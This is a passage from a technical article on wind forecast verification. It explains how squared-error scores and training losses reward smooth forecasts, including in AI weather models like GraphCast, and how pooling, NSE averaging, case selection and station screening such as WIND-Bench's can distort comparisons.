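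Timing errors matter more when the wind changes quickly. For a regular wave of amplitude A forecast with a timing error φ, measured as an angle, the MSE is A²(1 − cos φ). A flat forecast, which leaves the wave out, has an MSE of A²/2, so it scores better once the timing error exceeds 60 degrees, or a sixth of the wave's period. That is four hours for a daily cycle but one hour for a fluctuation that repeats every six hours.

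Position errors have the same effect. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a displacement of 50 km adds 1,600 times as much squared error for a feature with a wavelength of about 200 km as for an equally strong one of about 8,000 km. That figure uses an approximation for small displacements, and the exact formula gives about 1,300. Either way, minimising squared error strongly favours removing small features first.

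### Storm surges in the Adriatic

Campos-Caba, Alessandri and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing storm surge model performance*, encountered the double penalty in 34 years of simulated storm surges in the northern Adriatic. Two versions of their model used winds from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather on a grid of about 25 km. The simpler version treated the sea as a single layer, while the other simulated its vertical structure. A third version also simulated the vertical structure but used winds on a finer 3.3 km grid.

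According to the abstract, RMSE and correlation favoured the simplest version, but the average RMSEs in the text slightly favour the layered sea with coarse winds (0.075 m, against 0.077 m for the simplest version and 0.079 m for the layered sea with fine winds). Both accounts rank the version with fine winds worst, although it reproduced the highest surges best at most of the six tide gauges. The model systematically underestimated the peaks with coarse winds, while fine winds produced stronger peaks but somewhat larger timing errors.

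Campos-Caba and colleagues checked this explanation with an artificial sine wave. They compared a forecast that had the right amplitude but the wrong timing with one that had the right timing but half the amplitude. The half-amplitude forecast scored better on RMSE, MAE and correlation. By the formulas above, it has a lower MAE and RMSE once the other forecast's timing error exceeds 29 degrees, or just under two hours of a daily cycle.

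As a remedy, they sort the forecasts and observations separately, compare their percentiles from 0 to 100, and average the absolute differences. This average was 0.004 m with the fine winds and 0.011 m for the simplest version. It shows whether a model produces high surges as often as they occur, but it does not measure timing, so shuffling the forecasts would not change it.

They therefore also propose adding it to the MAE. For the sine wave, the half-strength forecast then scores better only when the timing error exceeds 60 degrees, or four hours of a daily cycle, instead of 29 degrees. The sum is a reasonable compromise, but the method doesn't justify weighting the two parts equally. At Caorle and Monfalcone, the sum favoured the layered model with coarse winds, probably because the fine winds made some surges too high there.

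Their case for the fine-wind version relies partly on its greater sophistication and on earlier research supporting its approach, both of which are weak evidence about these particular simulations. The percentiles are better evidence, though differences of a few millimetres in the average score would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to close a flood barrier.

### Smoothing in AI weather models

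The double penalty became more important when developers began to train weather models on squared error. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather learned from decades of past weather and matched or surpassed ECMWF's physics-based model on many scores in 2023. A model trained on squared error learns to average over the possible courses of the weather, whereas a physics-based model calculates one of them. The averaged forecasts become smoother as the range increases.

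Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show mathematically why squared error favours forecasts that are too smooth. They break each weather map into waves of different lengths. At each wavelength, squared error is lowest when the ratio of forecast to true amplitude equals the correlation between forecast and truth. Small features are harder to predict, so their correlation is lower and the ratio that minimises squared error is lower too. The team also tracked a coarse version of GraphCast through its training. At a wavelength of about 400 km, the amplitude ratio and the correlation stayed close together after the first adjustments.

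Bris, a regional AI model trained to minimise MSE, did well on that measure but underestimated the maximum wind in Storm Poly. In *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026), its six-hour forecast for the storm's mature phase had a maximum wind of 23.5 m/s. The physics-based forecast had 26.1 m/s, and the analysis, the best estimate of what happened, had 26.4 m/s. Bris nevertheless had the more accurate wind forecast overall.

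Most models predict the eastward and northward components of wind separately. The root-mean-square vector error of these forecasts also favours speeds that are slightly too low whenever the direction is uncertain. If the true wind is 10 m/s and the forecast direction is wrong by an angle θ, the forecast speed with the smallest vector error is 10 × cos θ m/s, which is 8.7 m/s for an error of 30 degrees.

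### Changing the training

Subich and colleagues change the error that the model minimises. For a single wavelength, let a(f) and a(o) be the forecast and true amplitudes and r their correlation. The squared error splits in the same way as the MSE of a single series:

[a(f) − a(o)]² + 2 a(f) a(o) (1 − r)

A model can shrink the second term by lowering a(f). The modified spherical-harmonic loss replaces the product a(f) a(o) with the larger of the two squares:

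[a(f) − a(o)]² + 2 max[a(f)², a(o)²] (1 − r)

Lowering a(f) below a(o) increases the first term of the modified error and leaves the second unchanged. If r is 0.5 and the true amplitude is 1, lowering the forecast amplitude from 1 to 0.5 reduces the ordinary squared error from 1.00 to 0.75 but raises the modified error from 1.00 to 1.25.

Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast with the modified loss and report that its effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but these two figures use different criteria. At five days, 1,250 km is the wavelength at which the original model had lost a quarter of the energy, whereas 160 km is roughly where the retrained model began to have too much energy. The retrained model's tropical cyclones were about as strong as those in ECMWF's analysis, and its errors in their position did not increase.

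The retrained model's strong winds were also more realistic at North American weather stations, though still too weak. Two per cent of the observed winter winds exceeded about 11.5 m/s. In the analysis, that threshold was about 10 m/s. The retrained model closely matched the analysis, while the original GraphCast's threshold was lower still. When GraphCast was retrained with absolute error instead, its forecasts became moderately sharper at medium scales, but the smoothing remained.

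*FastNet* (Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues, 2025) tested the same approach on a model from Britain's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. The small features became more realistic, and the RMSE rose by only a few per cent. It also tested an error measure that treats speed and direction separately and gives speed extra weight. This reduced the slow bias, but forecasts of the very highest winds were still too low, and the direction became less accurate in strong winds.

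The training loss also affects a model's RMSE, and choosing between models by RMSE can favour the blurrier one. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) compares two models trained with different losses. The model with the lower RMSE at long range was visibly blurrier. The other, whose loss compared compressed representations of the weather, kept much more fine detail even after 15 days.

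Another solution is to train a model to produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. GenCast does this by starting from random noise, and *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that it distributes energy across scales more realistically than an earlier approach based on GraphCast. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which introduces a competing model, reports that GenCast has too much energy at small scales. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested AI models that produce many forecasts on tropical cyclones in 2025. It found signs that the forecasts were too similar to one another and that their winds were still too weak at intermediate ranges.

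### When a smooth forecast is the right one

If a user asks for the mean, a smooth forecast is correct, because squared error is consistent for the mean. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, defend AI models on these grounds, arguing that the muted extremes follow from the quantity the developers chose to predict and are not a defect. Comparing such a forecast with a single run of a physics-based model confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

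This argument is strong where users want the mean, as a power trader may for each hour's output. It is weaker where they use the forecast wind speed in further calculations. In the example of the peak that could come in any of three hours, the smooth forecast is 7.7 m/s in each hour. Where turbine output rises with the cube of the wind speed, that implies 23% less energy than one hour at 11 m/s and two at 6 m/s. The smooth forecast also has no hours above 10 m/s, although one is certain.

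Smoothing does not explain all of the AI models' good scores. Subich and colleagues note that GraphCast's developers allowed for the best possible blurring in their comparisons, to check that its advantage did not come only from smoothing. The same check is worth doing whenever a smooth forecast beats a sharp one on RMSE.

### Checking for smoothing

The simplest check is to divide the standard deviation of the forecasts by that of the observations, after removing the daily and seasonal cycles from both. The ratio should be close to 1 for a forecast meant to show a realistic course of the weather, and close to the correlation between forecasts and observations for a good forecast of the mean. The six-hour forecast used throughout has a ratio of 0.51 and a correlation of 0.985, so it varies too little by either standard.

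ECMWF's developers show changes in forecast spread beside the RMSE in their scorecard for the 2025 version of AIFS. They deliberately kept its forecasts about as smooth as the previous version's, which makes it more credible that the scores improved by about 4–6% because the forecasts were better, rather than from extra smoothing.

A single ratio for all scales can hide missing detail, because large weather systems contain most of the energy. A spectrum shows the energy at each wavelength. In *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026), two models that each issue a single forecast had 24% and 47% of the true energy in 10-metre wind at the finest scale after 24 hours. Mosaic, the paper's own model, had 97%. A compressed version of Mosaic had 102%, but the excess was an artefact of its coarser internal grid. Energy close to 100% therefore does not prove that the small features are in the right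 places, or even that they are real.

Counts at a few thresholds may be more useful to users of wind forecasts. The frequency bias is the number of hours forecast above a threshold divided by the number observed above it. A value below 1 at 20 m/s means that gales were forecast too rarely, but the cause may be a general low bias rather than smoothing. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) warns that smoothing and bias can affect such counts differently. A second threshold in light wind helps to tell the two apart. A forecast that is too low everywhere has too few gales and too many calm hours, while one that is too smooth has too few of both.

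AIFS forecasts of cloud cover were too smooth. The sky at weather stations was most often either clear or completely overcast, but AIFS forecast partial cloud too often and the two extremes too rarely.

### The trap of choosing cases by what happened

Testing forecasts of strong wind only on the hours when strong wind occurred makes even good forecasts look too low. Suppose that whenever a forecaster says 15 m/s, the wind turns out to be 10, 15 or 20 m/s equally often. These forecasts are right on average. But if an evaluator looks only at the hours with 20 m/s, every one of these forecasts is 5 m/s too low, while someone who always forecasts 20 m/s gets a perfect score.

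*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) names this problem and warns that when forecasts are tested only on observed extremes, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". The same objection applies when Campos-Caba and colleagues compare their models on the highest 1% of observed surges, because that test does not count high surges that a model forecast but that did not occur.

The same choice reversed the rankings when Biegert and colleagues compared AI and physics-based models on record-breaking weather. The table gives their results for record winds over land in 2022, for forecasts 1 to 10 days ahead. Aurora is an AI model from Microsoft.

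| Model | Observed records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |
| GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

The physics-based model predicted records about as often as they occurred, but most of those predictions were wrong in place or time. Aurora predicted far fewer records, and almost two thirds of those predictions were right. A test that uses only the cases where a record was observed includes the 90% of records that Aurora missed but leaves out the physics-based model's false alarms.

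Wessel and colleagues found a similar effect for heat. On days with record temperatures, ECMWF's single high-resolution run was warmer than ECMWF's ensemble average more than 80% of the time. The single run therefore had a much lower RMSE on those days, but Wessel and colleagues do not consider it the better forecast.

Biegert and colleagues also used a threshold-weighted squared error that Taggart proposed in 2022. It covers every hour but gives no penalty when forecast and observation are both below the threshold t. Above the threshold, the ordinary squared error applies. The other cases are

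(o − t)² for a miss

(f − t)² + 2(f − t)(t − o) for a false alarm

With a threshold of 20 m/s, the score gives a penalty of 4 when the forecast is 18 m/s and the observation is 22 m/s, and a penalty of 12 when the two values are swapped. Although the score is consistent for the mean, it therefore penalises this false alarm three times as heavily as the equivalent miss. On this measure, the physics-based model was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer ranges. Biegert and colleagues caution that the score may not suit users for whom a missed storm is worse than a false alarm.

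To check for bias in strong winds, it is better to group the hours by forecast wind speed than by observed wind speed. If the observed wind averages 20 m/s over all the hours with a forecast of 20 m/s, the forecasts at that level are unbiased as forecasts of the mean. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains why grouping by observed speed cannot show this. However, a very smooth model may never forecast 20 m/s, which leaves no hours to check at that level. Missed gales and false alarms can be counted instead.

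## Combining results from many stations

A weather service that scores its wind forecasts at a thousand stations gets a thousand RMSEs, but most readers want one number. The service can pool the hourly data from all stations and compute one score, or it can score each station separately and average the results. Which method it uses can determine which of two forecasts scores better.

### Two forecasts at three stations

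Suppose a valley, a plain and a ridge have equally long wind records, and forecasts A and B cover the same hours at all three. Speeds and errors are in m/s.

| Station | Mean wind | Standard deviation | RMSE of A | RMSE of B | NSE of A | NSE of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Plain | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ridge | 12 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

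B's RMSE is a third lower than A's in the valley and 7% higher on the ridge. Pooling averages the squared errors over all hours. For A, this average is (0.81 + 2.25 + 9.00)/3 = 4.02, so the pooled RMSE is its square root, 2.0 m/s. The ridge supplies 75% of A's squared error, so the pooled RMSE mainly measures how well a forecast does on the ridge.

| Summary | A | B | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
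| Pooled RMSE | 2.00 | 2.07 | A |
| Mean of the station RMSEs | 1.80 | 1.77 | B |
| Median of the station RMSEs | 1.50 | 1.50 | Tie |
| Pooled NSE | 0.88 | 0.87 | A |
| Mean of the station NSEs | 0.56 | 0.70 | B |
| Median of the station NSEs | 0.75 | 0.72 | A |

The rule that links the RMSE to the MAE at one station also links the pooled RMSE to the station RMSEs:

pooled RMSE² = (mean of station RMSEs)² + variance of station RMSEs

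For A, this is 3.24 + 0.78 = 4.02. Pooling therefore gives extra weight to stations with large errors, just as the RMSE gives extra weight to hours with large errors. With the MAE, pooling and averaging give the same number if the stations' records are equally long.

If an error of 3 m/s does the same harm everywhere, the ridge should account for a large share of the score, and the pooled RMSE is a reasonable choice. A public weather service might prefer to judge each place's forecasts relative to the usual wind there, which favours averaging a normalised score across stations.

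### Credit for knowing which station is windier

A's pooled NSE of 0.88 is higher than its NSE at any of the three stations. The reference forecast explains why. Pooling replaces each station's own mean with the mean of all the observations, 6.33 m/s, which is a terrible forecast for both a valley that averages 2 m/s and a ridge that averages 12. The variance of the pooled observations has two parts:

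average variance within stations + variance of the station means = 15.33 + 17.56 = 32.89

The pooled NSE is 1 − 4.02/32.89 = 0.88. More than half of the variance in the denominator comes from differences between the stations, which can be predicted from a table of averages. Forecasting each station's own mean every hour would give an NSE of zero at every station but a pooled NSE of 0.53 and a pooled correlation of 0.73.

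Using each station's own mean as the reference removes this credit and lowers A's pooled score to 1 − 4.02/15.33 = 0.74. The pooled score is then an average of the station NSEs weighted by each station's variance, so the ridge gets 78% of the weight.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, describe the same problem for forecasts of events. They imagine two islands where the weather is pure chance and every forecast is a random draw from the island's own climate. The event is a temperature above zero. One of their measures is the equitable threat score, which counts correct forecasts of the event after allowing for lucky hits. Each island alone scores zero. The pooled score is 0.30 if one island's mean is one standard deviation above zero and the other's is one below, and 0.84 if the means are two standard deviations above and below.

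Hamill and Juras's next experiment shows how a more variable place can dominate the combined score. Forecasts had no skill on one island and a score of 0.42 on the other, and the combined score was 0.19, close to the midpoint. They then tripled the spread of temperatures on the second island, which made the event much more common there. That island's score rose to 0.53 and the combined score rose to 0.50, because more than 98% of the hits now came from there.

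The effect was also large in real data. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over the United States, using 25 years of Januaries and Februaries. The pooled score was about 0.415, compared with about 0.28 when they scored six groups of places with similar rain frequencies separately and averaged the results.

They suggest defining the event by each place's own climate, such as the windiest 5% of hours at each station. This makes the event equally common everywhere, but it doesn't help a crane operator whose legal wind limit is the same on the ridge as in the valley. They also suggest checking that a forecast based only on local climatology scores zero before using the measure on anything else. This check is easy to do and worth adopting generally.

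### When the whole scores higher than its parts

The same thing can happen at a single station when someone divides its record by season or by wind speed. *The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a river model with an NSE of 0.77 for one period and 0.75 for the next, which contains a flood. The NSE for the two periods together is 0.80, higher than for either period alone.

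A short derivation shows what is and isn't possible. Let E be the sum of squared errors in one part of the record and V the sum of squared deviations from that part's own mean, so that the part's NSE is 1 − E/V. For two parts together,

NSE of the whole = 1 − (E₁ + E₂) / (V₁ + V₂ + D)

D is the extra variation that comes from differences between the parts' means, and it cannot be negative. If D is zero, the NSE of the whole lies between those of the parts. A positive D enlarges the denominator and raises the NSE, sometimes above that of the best part. The NSE of the whole can therefore never be lower than that of the worst part, as Klotz and colleagues also prove.

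A pooled NSE can be lower than the NSE of one of its parts. If the valley and the ridge had the same mean wind, A's pooled NSE would be 1 − 9.81/37 = 0.735, slightly below the ridge's 0.75. Two of the paper's referees, Lieke Melsen and Wouter Knoben, therefore overstated the result when they wrote in the published review that the whole never scores below any of its parts. Knoben's practical warning still holds, because an NSE for a whole year and an NSE for one winter within it are not directly comparable.

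Klotz and colleagues tested the effect by adding noise to the flow record of one American river and adjusting the noise until the low flows and the high flows each had a chosen NSE. With the low-flow NSE fixed at 0.5, the NSE of the whole record exceeded the higher of the two parts' NSEs by the most when the high-flow NSE was also 0.5 and low flows made up 90% of the record. In that case, the few high flows were furthest from the mean of the low flows.

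They remove the effect by dividing the MSE of every part by the same variance, taken from a reference period such as the one used to build the model, and subtracting the result from 1. This modified score depends only on the MSE, and the MSE of the whole always lies between the MSEs of its parts. In one dry river basin, the ordinary NSE was below zero in four separate years but above 0.7 for the whole period. The modified score varied less from year to year, and its value for the whole period lay within the range of the yearly values.

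Using the same fixed variance at every station keeps the pooled score within the range of the station scores, but it doesn't make the stations comparable. With 15.33 m²/s² as the divisor at all three wind stations, A scores 0.95 in the valley, 0.85 on the plain and 0.41 on the ridge, and the pooled score of 0.74 now lies between them. However, the valley has the best score even though A hardly improves on the valley's mean. Klotz and colleagues present their score as an aid to thinking, not as a replacement for the NSE.

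### What an average of NSEs asks for

Averaging the station NSEs avoids the credit for knowing which station is windier, but it gives the stations very unequal weights. With s for each station's standard deviation, the average over n stations is

mean NSE = 1 − (1/n) Σ (MSE / s²)

The variances are 1 m²/s² in the valley and 36 m²/s² on the ridge, so a given reduction in MSE raises the mean NSE 36 times as much in the valley as on the ridge. B's lower error in the valley adds 0.15 to the mean NSE. Its higher error on the ridge subtracts only 0.01, although MSE rises nearly three times as much there as it falls in the valley.

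The weights can even change which forecast is best to issue. In *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that a forecaster scored by the average NSE over many series should not, in general, report the mean. The best forecast is a weighted mean, in which each possible series of observations counts in inverse proportion to its squared deviations from its own average:

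best forecast = E(wY) / E(w), where w = 1 / Σ (o − ō)²

Suppose a forecaster has to issue one wind speed for every hour of next week. The week will be either calm, with a mean of 4 m/s and a standard deviation of 1, or stormy, with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4, and both are equally likely. The mean is 8 m/s. In the weighted mean, the calm week counts 16 times as much as the stormy one, so the best forecast is

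(4 × 1 + 12 × 1/16) / (1 + 1/16) = 4.5 m/s

| Forecast (m/s) | Expected MSE | Expected NSE |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 24.5 | −8.5 |
| 4.5 | 37.0 | −1.9 |

Scoring many such weeks by their average NSE favours a forecast far below the mean, because calm weeks have small denominators and so their errors count more. Strong winds and large variability tend to occur together in wind data, so averaging NSE will usually favour low forecasts.

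It disappears if the spread of each series is known in advance, because the weight is then constant. Tyralis and Papacharalampous also show that the weighted and ordinary means agree for some symmetrical distributions and often move closer together as the series get longer. They may not move closer if the series can come from two regimes with different means and spreads, as in the example. A year of hourly data at one station is therefore much safer than a set of short storms and calms scored one by one.

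In a simulation with 10,000 series of 100 values, the ordinary and weighted means were practically the same for normally distributed data. With skewed data, each mean did better on its own measure. With skewed, correlated data whose mean changed, the average NSE was below zero for the ordinary mean and above zero for the weighted mean.

Series that hardly vary cause the most trouble, because dividing by a tiny variance can produce an enormous negative NSE. Tyralis and Papacharalampous describe a common fix in training, adding a constant to the standard deviation before squaring it. This limits the weight of these series but again changes which forecast is best. Another fix is to leave such stations out. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) scores a canal gauge by NSE only if it has at least 10 observations and enough variance, which leaves 71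 of 74 gauges. That is sensible, but the paper's RMSE and MAE pool every observation from every gauge, so they cover a slightly different set of gauges than the NSE does and weight them differently.

An average of skill scores depends on where the stations are, even when it is computed correctly. *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score* (2022) found that skill differed strongly between climate zones, although researchers use skill scores partly to remove such differences. Some zones with higher skill also had higher RMSEs in earlier work. The paper attributes this to the simple reference forecast, which does especially badly where the weather is hard to forecast and so leaves more room for improvement.

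### Medians, distributions and maps

Hydrologists often report the median NSE, because one station with an NSE of −50 can dominate the mean. But the median can hide failing stations, just as the median absolute error can hide missed storms. If A's NSE in the valley fell from 0.19 to −5, A's median would stay at 0.75, while its mean would drop to −1.17.

Medians can also mislead when comparing models. Suppose a new model changes the NSEs at three stations from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.6, 0.45 and 0.75. The median rises from 0.5 to 0.6, although the model got worse at two of the three stations. The median of the station-by-station changes is −0.05. *RiverScan* (2026), which presents a neural network for river flow, warns that the two calculations can have opposite signs, as they do here. The median change better shows what happened at a typical station, because it compares each station with itself.

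*Hapi* (2026), a study of river forecasts over a whole continent, compared its model with GloFAS, an established global flood forecasting system. For forecasts three days ahead, the median NSE was 0.776 for the model and 0.559 for GloFAS. The difference between these medians is 0.217, but the median of the differences at individual grid cells was 0.142. The model scored better at 79% of cells. At a typical cell, its flows were about 4% too low on average, a bias that did not appear in the pooled result.

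A pooled bias is especially easy to misread, because a forecast that is always 2 m/s too low on a ridge and 2 m/s too high in a valley has a pooled bias of zero. JWGFVR warns more generally that pooling can mask variations.

The remedy is to show the whole distribution. *Hapi* plots the share of cells that reach at least a given NSE. The plot stops at −1, but cells below that still count towards the shares, so the worst failures appear as a gap at the edge. If there is no room for a plot, a report can give the 10th percentile of the station scores and the number of stations that did worse than the reference in one line.

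A map shows where the failures are, which a distribution cannot. Ten stations with poor scores may have bad sensors if they are scattered across a country, but ten along one mountain range suggest a fault in the model. Grouping stations by type also shows differences that a single median would hide. In *RiverScan*, the median gain from linking gauges along the river was 0.028 at the tips of the network, where little water arrives from upstream, and 0.119 in another group of gauges.

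### Missing hours and clustered stations

Pooling gives each hour the same weight, so stations with more data count for more. If the ridge sensor lost a random half of its data, A's pooled RMSE would fall from 2.00 to 1.74 m/s, although no forecast had changed. The mean of the station RMSEs would stay about the same.

The problem is worse when the forecasts being compared are missing different hours. Suppose forecast A covers 100 hours in the valley and 900 on the ridge, with its usual RMSEs of 0.9 and 3.0 m/s. Forecast C covers 900 hours in the valley and 100 on the ridge, with RMSEs of 1.0 and 3.2 m/s. C is worse at both stations, but its pooled RMSE is lower, at 1.39 m/s compared with 2.86 m/s for A. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Scoring both forecasts on the same hours prevents it.

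Gaps in the data that depend on the weather also distort station averages. If 5% of the hours on the ridge are storms in which A's RMSE is 8 m/s, and the sensor ices up or breaks in all of them, A's measured RMSE on the ridge falls from 3.0 to 2.5 m/s. Reweighting can't recover the unobserved errors. Authors can at least show readers the risk by stating how much of a station's data is missing when nearby stations record strong winds.

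Averaging over stations gives a region with many sensors more weight than one with few. *WIND-Bench* (Bazlen, Buster and colleagues, 2026) contains hourly wind observations from the contiguous United States for 2021 to 2025. About 28% of the wind stations it lists are in the West region (California and Nevada), which covers less than a tenth of the area. Neighbouring stations often share errors, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

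One can reduce this effect by averaging the stations within each region first and then averaging the regions. For stations outside airports, *WIND-Bench* gives regional RMSEs for a US weather model from 2.17 m/s in the West to 3.10 m/s in the Northeast. The simple average of the nine regions is 2.62 m/s, and the average weighted by the number of wind stations listed is about 2.52 m/s. Clustering matters little here but could matter much more in a country with most of its sensors in one city.

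The right weights depend on how the forecasts are used. Weighting by land area makes sense for a map of wind speeds, by population for public warnings, and by installed capacity for wind power. A grid operator who cares only about national output should add up the farms' forecasts and their actual output before scoring. If one farm produces 10 MW more than forecast and another 10 MW less, the average absolute error per farm is 10 MW, but the error in the total is zero.

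### A sensor and a grid square

Most weather models forecast an average over a grid square, while an anemometer measures the wind at one point. A perfect forecast of the average would still differ from the reading if the sensor stood behind a barn. Suppose the forecast has an RMSE of 1.0 m/s against the true average of the square, and the station differs from that average by a root-mean-square of 1.5 m/s. If the two differences are independent, the RMSE against the station is

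√(1.0² + 1.5²) = 1.80 m/s

Halving the forecast's own error to 0.5 m/s reduces the total only to 1.58 m/s, or 12%. Local differences can therefore make a large improvement in a model look small, although they don't reverse the ranking in this simple case. A competing forecast that is adjusted to each site can remove much of the 1.5 m/s due to local differences and score much better, even if it predicts the large-scale weather less well. That result is fair for someone who owns a turbine at the site, but misleading for a researcher who wants to know which model simulates the atmosphere better.

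Terrain makes some of these differences systematic. *Geographic variability in reanalysis wind speed biases* (Wang, Warder and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of British wind farms with simulations driven by ERA5's coarse grid of past winds. The study inferred wind speed errors from electricity output, assuming that wind explained most of the mismatch, and found the largest underestimates in the Scottish Highlands and the mountains of Wales. Correcting groups of nearby farms separately cut the error in simulated monthly output by more than 32%, a large enough reduction to suggest that much of the error was a steady local offset.

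Sensor height adds another offset. The anemometers in *WIND-Bench* stand between 2 and 10 metres above the ground, while the model forecasts the wind at 10 metres. By a standard formula for wind over open grass, the wind at 2 metres is about 28% weaker than at 10. Bazlen and colleagues could not correct for height because many networks don't record it. The networks also average the wind over different periods, such as two minutes at airports and ten minutes at fire-weather stations.

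These details can change a conclusion about where a model works. The model in *WIND-Bench* is the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), which the US weather agency NOAA runs on a 3 km grid. The table compares its two-hour forecasts with measurements from airport stations and from all other stations in two regions.

| Region | RMSE, airports (m/s) | RMSE, other stations (m/s) | Bias, airports (m/s) | Bias, other stations (m/s) |
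|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 1.54 | 3.10 | +0.39 | +2.66 |
| Southwest | 1.92 | 2.53 | −0.10 | +1.45 |

HRRR performs worst in the Southwest when judged at airports, but worst in the Northeast when judged at the other stations. Bazlen and colleagues think this is because airports are flat and open, whereas many other stations are near trees or have sensors below 10 metres.

Decomposing the MSE supports them. Subtracting the squared bias from the squared RMSE in the Northeast and taking the square root leaves an error of about 1.5 m/s at airports and 1.6 m/s elsewhere. These values are approximate because the published figures are averages over stations. Almost all the difference between the two networks is therefore a steady offset. This offset may be a real forecast error for someone living among the trees, but a low sensor would also produce it, and the RMSE cannot distinguish the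 two.

Ireland has a similar problem with fewer stations. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Spatio-Temporal Models for Wind Speed Prediction*, Organ, Upton and colleagues (2025) count 23 official wind stations, about one for every 3,000 square kilometres, and about 100 personal stations that have uploaded data. The personal stations generally recorded lower wind speeds than the official ones, but in four pairs of personal and official stations less than 15 km apart, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.86. After the researchers removed stations with too many gaps or too little agreement with their neighbours, 26 personal stations remained.

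Their test of agreement used rank correlation, so a station that always reads 40% too low can pass. This suits their purpose because they correct the bias afterwards, but the test alone would not be enough if the stations were used to score a forecast by RMSE. Their correction also relies on a weather model's reconstruction of past winds, so using the corrected stations to judge that model would be partly circular.

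### Screening stations against a weather model

*WIND-Bench* raises the question of circularity more directly, because it uses HRRR to decide which observations to trust. Bazlen and colleagues compare each station with the model's two-hour forecast for the nearest grid square, and remove the station for the year if its MAE exceeds 8 m/s, the 99.5th percentile across all stations. They also remove any hour with an error above 45 m/s. Finally, they divide each station's record where the error shifts abruptly, and remove any segment of at least a week with a median error above 8 m/s.

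*WIND-Bench* avoids the usual check against neighbouring stations, with good reason. On 30 December 2021, a windstorm drove a destructive fire through Boulder County, Colorado. At 2 p.m., the strictest level of NOAA's existing quality control rejected 33 of 66 wind observations, including those from all four airport stations. *WIND-Bench* rejected four. The mean wind speed was 5.9 m/s in the data that passed NOAA's check and 9.8 m/s in *WIND-Bench*. A forecast of 6 m/s for the whole county would have looked unbiased against the NOAA data but nearly 4 m/s too low against the fuller set.

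Removing the stations whose observations differ most from a model's forecasts always improves the model's average score. The size of the improvement depends on how the station scores are combined. Suppose 995 of 1,000 stations have an MAE of 2 m/s and the other five have an MAE of 10 m/s. Removing those five stations lowers the average MAE from 2.04 to 2.00 m/s, or by 2%. If the RMSEs are 2.5 and 12 m/s, the pooled RMSE falls from 2.63 to 2.50 m/s, or by 5%. The median station score doesn't change in either case.

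Most stations above the limit probably have faulty sensors, since an average error of 8 m/s over a whole year is very large. But a working sensor on a mountaintop where the wind averages 15 m/s would also exceed the limit if the model forecast 6 m/s there. HRRR is known to perform poorly in such places. According to earlier research cited by Bazlen and colleagues, it underpredicts about 99% of winds above 20 m/s in Colorado and Wyoming.

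Other filters remove the calmest stations. *WIND-Bench* drops a station if its wind stays below 1 m/s for 95% of the year, on the grounds that it does not represent its surroundings. HRRR tends to forecast too much wind at sheltered sites, so this filter also removes some of HRRR's larger errors. The filter is reasonable for judging a forecast of the grid-square average, but not a forecast for people who live in sheltered places.

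Bazlen and colleagues report keeping 96.7% of Colorado's 2021 observations above 10 m/s, compared with 52.0% under NOAA's strictest check. The 96.7% is a pooled result, and 86% of the observations behind it are between 10 and 15 m/s.

| Wind speed (m/s) | Observations before screening | Kept by NOAA's check | Kept by *WIND-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 64,282 | 56% | 98% |
| 15–20 | 8,162 | 30% | 95% |
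| 20–25 | 1,371 | 9% | 87% |
| 25–30 | 191 | 4% | 70% |
| 30–35 | 67 | 3% | 33% |
| 35–40 | 31 | 6% | 10% |

*WIND-Bench* keeps far more strong-wind readings than NOAA's check at almost every speed, but it rejects a growing share as wind speed increases. Many of the rejected readings must be false. Of the 312 Colorado readings above 50 m/s, for example, NOAA's check kept 51 and *WIND-Bench* kept none. When Bazlen and colleagues examined readings that high at two Gulf Coast stations, they found isolated spikes in otherwise quiet weather. The counts do not show how many of the rejected readings between 25 and 35 m/s were real, or which filter removed them.

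The screening probably makes HRRR look only slightly better than it is in an average over all stations and hours. The average bias outside airports in the Northeast is still 2.66 m/s, so stations with large disagreements remain. The risk of distortion is greater for scores limited to mountains or gales, where a few deleted records can be a large part of the sample. It is greater still in comparisons of HRRR with a model that forecasts mountain winds better, because that model's better forecasts don't count at stations removed for HRRR's errors.

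The abrupt shifts are better evidence of a broken sensor than the size of the error, because a mountain causes much the same kind of error every year, whereas the error from a failing bearing or a change of equipment often begins on an identifiable date. A user comparing HRRR with another model could restore the stations that failed only the yearly limit of 8 m/s, check them by hand, and report the ranking with and without them.

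## Whether a difference in scores is real, and what to report

Even after an analyst has chosen a measure, a divisor and a way of combining stations, the result depends on which hours were in the test. A score from a limited record only estimates what the forecast would score in the long run. To show how far off such an estimate can be, Messner and colleagues rescored the three models from their Australian wind farm, each fitted to minimise a different error, on only the first 200 of the 6,789 test hours.

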